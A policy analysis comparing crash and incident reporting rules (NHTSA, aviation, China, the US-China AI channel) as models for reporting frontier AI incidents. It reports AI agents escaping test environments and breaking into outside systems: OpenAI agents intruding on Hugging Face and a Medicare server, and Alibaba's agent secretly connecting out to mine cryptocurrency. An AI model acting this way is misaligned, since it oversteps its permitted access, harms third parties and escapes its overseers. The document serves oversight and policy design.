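The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its current crash-reporting rule, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It binds only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, 106 of them as of May 2026. Crashes involving prototypes on public roads can also be reportable, so a company cannot argue, as an AI developer might in Europe, that the rule doesn't apply to a system still under test.

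The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and one of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
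- a vehicle in the crash hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag inflated
- a vehicle needed towing (automated driving systems only)

Milder crashes involving automated driving systems go into a report due by the 15th of the following month. A crash belongs in this report if it probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. A crash that caused less damage also belongs if it involved no other vehicle or began with the automated car hitting something.

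These reporting triggers depend on observable facts, such as whether an air bag inflated, so a company doesn't have to judge who was at fault or how bad things might have become. Under the 30-second rule, it also can't avoid reporting a crash because a human took over just before the impact. SB 53 takes nearly the opposite approach, because its test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" requires a company to judge how much the risk increased.

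The reporting period starts when the company has "notice", meaning any information from any source that a reportable crash happened or allegedly happened. A news story or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not verified it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a five-day reporting period of this kind would have expired by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have waited to understand more of the facts, because a company that lacks some of the details must send what it has and update the report later.

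Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What changed in 2025

Under the previous version, companies had to report severe crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth. The 2025 amendment replaced this with the five-day deadline and required updates only when a company learns something new. It also added the $1,000 damage threshold, shortened the form, and mostly ended duplicate reports of the same crash by two companies.

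NHTSA made these changes to reduce paperwork. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice renewing the order, estimates two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry. That averages about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies NHTSA expects to cover, or roughly a month of one person's time. The largest AI developers could easily spare that much staff time, although a break-in by an AI agent probably takes longer to describe than a collision.

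Cutting the monthly report that companies had to file even if they had no crashes seems a mistake. Without that report, a company can leave a crash unreported without having told NHTSA anything false. NHTSA can still catch some unreported crashes by comparing the reports it gets with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

In the same notice, NHTSA refused requests to add near misses, citing the burden. It also declined to require independent verification, saying this would delay reports when the evidence is still fresh. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting "essential" to the agency's work. The order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

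### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA says only that it has received "thousands" of reports since 2021. It expects 9,574 submissions a year: 5,425 first reports about automated driving systems, 3,704 about Level 2 systems, and 445 updates.

Unlike California's office for AI incidents, NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. Anyone can download the company's name, the vehicle model, the month of the crash and usually a description of it. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items, including the description. NHTSA also removes the day from every date, so the public cannot check whether a company met the five-day deadline.

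The order does not collect mileage, so readers cannot use its data alone to compare companies' crash rates. Suppose company A reports 100 crashes in a year and company B reports 20. If A's cars drove 50 million miles and B's drove 4 million, B had the higher rate, with 5 crashes per million miles to A's 2.

Companies also differ in what share of their crashes they hear about. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. If B hears about half of its crashes, its true rate is 10 per million miles. Some crashes also appear more than once in the data because NHTSA cannot always match reports from different companies.

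The same problem would arise with AI incident counts, which depend on how many agents each company ran, what access they had, and how thoroughly the company searched its logs. By October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, while Anthropic's July disclosure concerned three, but this is poor evidence that Anthropic's agents behave better. Publishing bare counts would make the companies that searched most thoroughly look worst. To compare developers, an authority would have to collect something like mileage, perhaps hours of agent activity with internet access.

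### Cruise: a punctual report that left out the dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing and drove off. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. The car braked hard but ran her over, then stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

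A careful human driver might also have hit someone thrown into the road. The dragging was much more informative about Cruise's software, but Cruise left it out of its first accounts to three regulators.

| Regulator | Cruise's first account | Fuller account | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A call and a written report on 3 October, and a second report on 11 October, all without the dragging | Video on 3 October; written report on 3 November | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra oversight |
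| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars | A video on 3 October that stopped before the dragging, by the DMV's account | Full video on 13 October | Suspension of Cruise's permits on 24 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services | A phone call on 3 October that omitted the dragging | 18 October | $112,500 |

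Cruise sent NHTSA a video showing the dragging on 3 October. Its staff also tried to play the video on a call that day, but the part with the dragging failed to play, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Yet Cruise's written report that afternoon described the crash only up to the first stop, and so did its next report. In the September 2024 *Consent Order* that settled its case, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

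The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, unnamed in California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), and then asked Cruise for the rest of the footage. IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reported that Cruise disputed this and claimed it had shown the DMV "the full video" at the start. Either way, two agencies compared their separate accounts of the crash, which is an argument for sending AI incident reports to more than one office, or at least for letting the offices exchange them freely.

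The Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000. In November 2024 it also accepted a federal criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to obstruct NHTSA's investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance.

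The three payments come to $2,112,500, a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. Losing the permits was a far heavier penalty. Cruise halted its testing across the United States and dismissed nine executives over the crash, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. American officials can't impose a comparable penalty on a frontier developer, because it needs no permit to train a model or run it internally.

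The consent order also gave NHTSA some of the context that its crash reports lack. Cruise had to report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days. Cruise also reviewed its old crash reports and added missing details to four.

Of the four steps, Cruise noticed the crash, classified it correctly and filed on time, but its report was incomplete. NHTSA could treat the omission as a violation because its form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" of an incident, so a developer could more easily argue that an incomplete account was enough. An AI reporting form should cover what the system did before, during and after the event, including anything it did after staff first tried to stop it.

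### One report through the Aviation Safety Reporting System

Most aviation mistakes hurt nobody. A tired pilot might misread an instruction and climb a thousand feet too high, with no other aircraft nearby, then notice and descend. The pilot could keep quiet about it, and has a good reason to if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might impose a penalty.

The pilot can instead send an account to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA does not regulate airlines, so it cannot punish the pilot, and it removes identifying details from the report. With certain exceptions, the FAA may not use the report in enforcement, but air traffic control can still tell the FAA about the climb. NASA can then study the report alongside others. If several pilots have misread the same instruction, NASA can warn the industry that the wording is hazardous, so that it can be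 changed before it causes a collision.

The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, as Wei and Heim note, or over 40,000 a year on average. That is more than four times the number of mandatory reports NHTSA expects each year. The comparison is loose, because aviation is a bigger industry and the system accepts reports of events that did no harm, but it shows that people will report their own errors in large numbers if they feel safe doing so.

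Wei and Heim attribute this success partly to the protections and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. The protections were not enough on the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

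Aviation has compulsory reporting alongside its voluntary channel, which the Frontier Model Forum rightly says works for near misses. Airlines must tell the FAA about certain accidents and collisions. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body with no power to regulate, investigates incidents.

### When to compel and when to protect

Wei and Heim studied nine industries: aviation, rail, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, workplace safety and healthcare. The pattern across their cases is fairly consistent, but the cases are a survey of common practice rather than an experiment, so they cannot prove that a given design caused a good result.

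Mandatory reporting suits severe harms because companies would rather not disclose them. In MedWatch, the US regulator's database of problems with drugs and medical devices, manufacturers legally required to report supply an estimated 90% of the entries. One study in Wei and Heim's review found that when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Companies may have become more careful because they knew they would have to report. Governments can also impose too many requirements. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 between them, and some overlap.

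Protected voluntary channels suit events that only the person responsible may know about. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians were more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The agency that receives the reports should preferably not be a regulator, because a regulator frightens people who might report and may not want to hear about problems that make its own supervision look poor.

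Several industries also collect reports from more than one group. Wei and Heim found that the FAA maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of staff. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added information to another 7%. Pesticide reports come from sources ranging from farm workers to poison control centres. An AI regime that collected reports only from developers would lack this kind of cross-check, and it would have missed Hugging Face's account of the break-in it suffered.

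### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

A car crash usually leaves visible damage, and there may be witnesses, an ambulance or a police report that NHTSA can use to catch a company that doesn't report it. A break-in by an AI agent may leave nothing that the victim notices, as in the Medicare case, so a reporting deadline that runs from "notice" does not start until somebody looks for signs of the break-in.

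NHTSA's order also does not require manufacturers to look for crashes involving ordinary cars with driver assistance. This matters less for robotaxis, because their operators need cameras and sensors to run the service. An AI version of the order would have to include a duty to monitor for incidents.

The cause of a crash is also easier to narrow down. A crash happens in one place within seconds, and 30 seconds is a reasonable guess at how far back the automation might matter. A window that short would not have worked for the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved hundreds of agents and followed weeks of warning signs. But a developer can usually establish which model issued a command, so a law could base the duty to report on that fact and leave the longer history to a later update.

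NHTSA's experience strengthens the case for requiring a report when an observable event occurs, such as an agent entering a third party's system without authorisation. Depending on its wording, such a rule might have covered the events of late May, when agents used exposed credentials on Hugging Face's platform, as well as the July intrusion.

That earlier episode was minor, and NHTSA has found that minor scrapes seldom provide useful information about cars. Yet the episode was the best warning anyone had about the AI agents. A scraped bumper rarely means that the same car is about to do something much worse, but an agent that finds one unauthorised way out of a test may well use another. Lawmakers who borrow NHTSA's objective triggers should therefore be wary of borrowing its damage thresholds.

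Aviation's confidential reporting system would be harder to copy. Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would volunteer information as airlines do. They also note that unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, while AI companies have almost no unions. The FAA works closely with the industry it regulates, and a similar arrangement in AI could let companies steer their regulator.

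Anonymity is also harder to protect when few people could have made a report. Removing a pilot's name hides the pilot among thousands of colleagues, but only a few people at OpenAI used the prototype that led the July attack. If one of them had reported the agents' behaviour, the company could probably have guessed who it was from the description. A neutral office could reduce this risk by withholding details until it had similar reports from several developers, as long as it was free to warn a victim immediately. Bills in Congress have proposed setting up or exploring a voluntary AI reporting system at NIST, which, like NASA in aviation, does not regulate the companies concerned. For staff at a frontier developer, though, a legal ban on retaliation would probably matter more than having their names removed.

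## China's domestic reporting rules and what its developers publish

An AI laboratory in China may have only four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. But the four-hour rule covers damage to computer networks from any cause and was not written for AI. A Chinese developer whose agents escaped from a test and hacked a foreign company might not have to report the incident. China also has AI-specific rules, but the binding ones mostly concern services offered to the Chinese public.

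### Reporting a cybersecurity incident within hours

China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* translates all 14 articles. The measures apply to network operators, meaning anyone in China who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. This includes AI developers, and the reporting duty covers networks used only for testing because it isn't limited to commercial products.

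The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, explained the measures in its *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025). Under the measures, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and negatively affects the state, society or the economy. It may result from an attack, human error or a software fault.

An annex sorts incidents into four grades. The table gives some of the thresholds listed in AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025). An incident qualifies for a grade if it meets any one of that grade's thresholds.

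| Grade | Personal data leaked | Direct economic loss | Failure of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Over 1 million people | Over CNY 5 million | Over 10 minutes |
| Major | Over 10 million people | Over CNY 20 million | Over 1 hour |
| Particularly major | 100 million people or more | Over CNY 100 million | Over 6 hours |

Anything smaller is a "general" incident. The official reporting website offers only the three higher grades, so AnJie Broad think companies may not have to report general incidents, though the measures don't explicitly exempt them.

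These thresholds are much easier to apply than SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk". They are also far lower, since CNY 5 million is roughly $700,000 and California's figure for property damage is $1 billion. But they are still based on harm, so a near miss would not meet them.

Operators must grade an incident once they become aware of it. If it involves critical infrastructure, they must report it within one hour to the police and the authority responsible for protecting that infrastructure. Central government bodies have two hours to report to their own cyberspace office. Everyone else, including most AI developers, has four hours to report to the provincial office of the CAC.

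If the operator doesn't yet know the cause or likely consequences, it can first report only what happened, the damage so far and its response, and send the rest later. The deadline for the rest is unclear, because China Law Library gives 24 hours and the official form gives 72. The operator must submit a full analysis of causes, harm and responsibility within 30 days after dealing with the incident. Wei and Heim also recommend phased reporting, but not at this speed.

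The measures also partly cover incidents that contractors notice first. Operators must require their security and maintenance providers, by contract, to tell them about incidents. A firm that runs hacking tests for an AI developer might count as such a provider.

Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the penalties and the main duties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The highest penalty, under the personal information law, is CNY 50 million or 5% of the previous year's revenue, whichever is greater. Officials must punish a company and the staff responsible more heavily if a late, incomplete or false report leads to serious harm. They may reduce or waive the penalty for a company that had reasonable protections, limited the damage and reported on time. This provision protects companies less than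 the safe harbour in Moran's bill, because a company can't be sure of leniency when it decides whether to report.

### A Hugging Face case at a Chinese laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing had run OpenAI's July test and got the same result. No Chinese authority has published a ruling on such a case, so the analysis below is an interpretation of the rules' text.

The laboratory would be a network operator, and it wouldn't matter that the prototype was unreleased. But if the agents harmed a foreign company's network, its losses might not count. China Law Library's translation refers to networks, systems and data that network operators maintain, and the measures apply to operators in China. The required effect on "the state, society, and economy" also most naturally means China's own.

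The agents also took control of a server and later a cluster of machines inside OpenAI's network. At a Chinese laboratory, this would count as harm to the operator's own systems, but it would be reportable only if the harm were large enough. The agents are not known to have taken a million people's data. If the cost of an investigation counts as a direct loss, the CNY 5 million threshold might be easy to reach, since OpenAI's later review of its agents' records cost more than that every two days. The annex also includes "other" significant threats, so officials can treat an embarrassing attack on a foreign company as reportable if they want to.

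Even a clearly reportable case would be difficult to report within four hours. If the laboratory counted as aware when its alarm went off, as OpenAI's did on 19 July, the deadline would pass about an hour and a half before staff began to stop the test. The report would describe suspicious traffic on a research network, with no mention of Hugging Face. If the laboratory counted as aware only when it connected the agents to the break-in, as OpenAI did on 20 July, the report would be much more useful and would probably still arrive before any public statement.

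Operators must also promptly report suspected crimes to the police, and the CAC's explanation doesn't tie this duty to an incident's grade. A laboratory whose AI agents had broken into another company's systems might therefore have to report itself, though an unintended break-in may not be a crime.

The measures cover AI only as a network-security matter. The events of late May would almost certainly have gone unreported, because an agent that reaches the internet without permission has not yet harmed a network. The Medicare breach would probably be excluded too, since it took place on a foreign server and did little damage. In AnJie Broad's translation, the official form covers the cause of an incident but has no field for whether an AI model was involved.

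### Rules written for AI

Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. The provider must also report users who break the law with its service. But Article 2 excludes the development of models that a company does not offer to the public in China. These measures would therefore not require a company to report its own agent for hacking somebody during a test, although it would have to report a customer who used its chatbot for hacking.

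The newer rules on human-like interaction are narrower still. Five agencies issued them in April 2026, and they apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer people in China continuing emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They would not cover an agent that hacks servers. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* summarises Article 13 as requiring providers to identify security risks to users promptly and take emergency steps.

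In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards body, TC260, went further by publishing a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks them by severity, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described an event like the Hugging Face one almost exactly. It lists models that exploit flaws in a test environment to break out and enter real outside systems to improve their test results. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told Chinese state television that the framework is guidance, though regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)).

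Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, warned on 1 September about frontier models that had escaped safety tests and reached real production systems, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. In May, the CAC and two other agencies had issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It calls on developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which carries a Reuters report.

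| Text | Legal force | Would it cover an escape from a test and a break-in abroad? (reading of the text) |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding | Only as a network-security matter, and only if the harm counts and is large enough |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | No, unless the event involves a service for the public in China |
| Human-like interaction measures (2026) | Binding | No |
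| Emergency-response guide (2025) | Guidance | Perhaps, if the event involves a generative AI service |
| Policy on agents (2026) | Government policy | It names loss of control as a risk |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | It names this kind of event as a risk |

The gap may close, as China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety that could include a duty to report. The State Council, China's cabinet, has also called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The AI clause that lawmakers added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 won't close the gap by itself. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, treats the clause as a statement of principle that places no direct duty on most companies.

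### What the state can find out, and what the public can

The Chinese government can get information about AI services before anyone reports an incident. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register them with the authorities, and many also need a security assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun. Under Article 19 of the generative AI measures, officials can inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help.

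Officials can learn a good deal about products through these powers, but less about an unreleased model's recent behaviour, because a registration describes a system at one moment and the inspection power in Article 19 covers services for the public. Under the new framework, officials want to combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that China still lacks regular expert testing of models' safeguards (CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Reuters.

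Very little of this information reaches the public. None of the 14 articles in the incident reporting measures provides for publishing reports or even a yearly count, and none requires operators to warn victims, though other laws may require a warning when personal data leaks. The public can also report incidents through a hotline and website, so a Chinese victim could tell the authorities about a break-in before the developer did.

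Enforcement against AI companies intensified in 2026. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors, neither of which has much to do with agents that escape from tests.

### What Chinese developers disclose

Chinese developers publish some safety results, but outside assessors have found their disclosure weak. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety evaluation. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Meta and xAI scored about as badly as the Chinese companies, so country alone doesn't explain the low grades.

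At least one Chinese company has disclosed an incident that resembles the American ones. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba about an agent model called ROME, reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the company's training servers. The team first treated it as an ordinary security problem, then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the agent was responsible. Without being instructed to, it had opened a concealed connection to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

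The researchers' first guess was wrong, and OpenAI's security team made the same mistake on 5 July 2026, half a year after the paper came out. Anyone who had read the paper would have had a reason to look at the agents as well as the server. But the account was a small part of a long paper on training a model, and the episode involved no known break-in at another organisation. Under the incident reporting measures, Alibaba probably wouldn't have had to report it unless its losses passed CNY 5 million.

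Outsiders found another case in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, researchers told Reuters. The British testers had the first-hand knowledge of this incident. Chinese companies often release models that anyone can download and run, so a reporting duty that applies only to developers would miss much of what those models do.

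Far fewer such incidents are publicly known at Chinese companies than at American ones, but that is poor evidence of safety. Anthropic found its three breaches only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its test logs, and a company that hasn't done a similar search can't know whether it has anything to disclose. The gap is equally poor evidence of concealment, because a Chinese laboratory may run fewer agents with internet access, or may have reported an incident to the CAC, which the measures don't require to publish it.

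### Which agencies would hold the information

If China wanted to warn another government about an incident at a Chinese laboratory, the information would most likely come from the CAC. Its provincial offices receive the reports, and the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, hosts the reporting website. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, would know about suspected crimes and attacks on critical infrastructure.

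The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and telecommunications, the *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*. It covers incidents in China in which someone tampers with, leaks or illegally obtains data. MIIT might therefore hear about stolen data, but it might hear about an AI agent's conduct only if the incident involved data.

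The Foreign Ministry, rather than any of these agencies, led China's side when the two governments first held formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. It did so through its department for North America and Oceania. The CAC, MIIT, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, had supporting roles, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

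So the diplomats who would probably send a warning are not the officials who receive the reports. For a major incident at an ordinary company, the provincial office must inform the national CAC within an hour, so the national CAC should know within five hours of the company becoming aware. For a less serious "significant" incident, the CAC's explanation sets no deadline for the provincial office to pass on the report, which could stay in the province. The measures also set no deadline for the CAC to tell the Foreign Ministry, which would matter if that ministry operated China's end of the incident channel agreed with the United States in September 2026.

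## The US-China talks and the incident channel agreed in September 2026

In late September 2026, after more than two years of intermittent talks, the United States and China announced that they would set up a direct line for AI incidents. By 21 November, after another summit, they had not published what counts as an incident, what a warning must contain, or what the country that receives one must do. Neither government has said which agency will run its end of the channel.

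### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led China's. The meeting ended without a joint statement, a shared project or any rules, according to Geopolitechs. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to export controls on chips and other American pressure on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, which the United States did not endorse.

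Despite these disputes, both sides called the meeting constructive and said they wanted to continue the talks. But after Trump returned to office in 2025, Washington was lukewarm about resuming them, and its dealings with Beijing over AI turned mostly to chips and computing power.

Presidents Biden and Xi reached one narrow agreement in the meantime. When they met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, the two countries' leaders had never before formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. Each government can keep this promise by giving orders to its own armed forces. An incident channel is harder to operate because a government also needs information from private companies.

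Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that they had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that they were hard to propose to a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a best-practices protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal or terrorist groups.

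In May, Bessent talked about people who might get hold of a model. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and by September the American agenda had widened.

### The proposal in New York

Early that month, the United States was considering asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to an anonymous source cited by Reuters (Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The arrangement would have resembled the Frontier Model Forum's private channel with Chinese companies added, and governments might have learned as little from it as from the Forum's channel.

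Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He described the proposal as a channel for communication rather than a treaty, and said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

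In its first public responses, China did not say whether it accepted. Its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, confirmed the two sides had discussed AI and called the talks "not bad". Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. On 24 September the Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their existing mechanism for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

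This moved the AI talks from the diplomats who had met in Geneva to trade officials. Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads it for China. Chen's sources had mentioned another candidate, Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's policies on technology, AI and semiconductors. He Lifeng has a working relationship with Bessent, which may help the two sides set up a line quickly.

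The drawback is that neither man's team receives incident reports from AI developers. In China those reports go to the Cyberspace Administration. In the United States, no federal law specifically requires developers to report AI incidents. If AI agents at an American company did serious damage in China, Bessent could warn He only if the company told the federal government or somebody else found out.

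### Two announcements of one agreement

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The ministry's account of his remarks on AI does not mention an incident channel. Before the summit, Trump had written that super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

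The White House announced the channel late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own version the next day. The two versions' passages on AI are almost identical, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
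|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
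| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term SI, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House almost certainly means AI in general, since Trump proposed SI as a new name for it. If anyone read the term literally, though, the channel might leave out the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

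The two dates are easier to reconcile. On 28 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the next dialogue would take place before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. "By November" alone could have meant before the month began. The ministry also counted the September talks as the first session.

A more important difference is that Bessent had proposed a national security threshold, which neither government's published text includes. Read literally, "incidents" could cover agents that copied public data from a government website. If the national security test still applies, a break-in as large as the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what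 notice each side would give.

In the days after the summit, Chinese and US officials emphasised different parts of the agreement. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). His spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role. Bessent was more specific about the dangers, saying later talks could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

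The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They have not explained which channel an official should use if the AI system at fault belongs to the armed forces.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The word "serious" slightly narrowed the September text, but he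 did not define it. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he also did not say whether the channel was working.

Bessent said in the speech that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The owner of a server under attack by AI agents may not be able to tell whose agents they are, as Hugging Face could not in July. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese server during a botched test, Chinese officials might mistake the attack for a deliberate operation. A prompt warning from the US government could make that mistake less likely, if Chinese officials believed it.

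Six days later, in the same week as a summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Bloomberg's report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

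Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese readout, the two sides also pledged greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for their overall relationship. The United States had not published its own account by the time of Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

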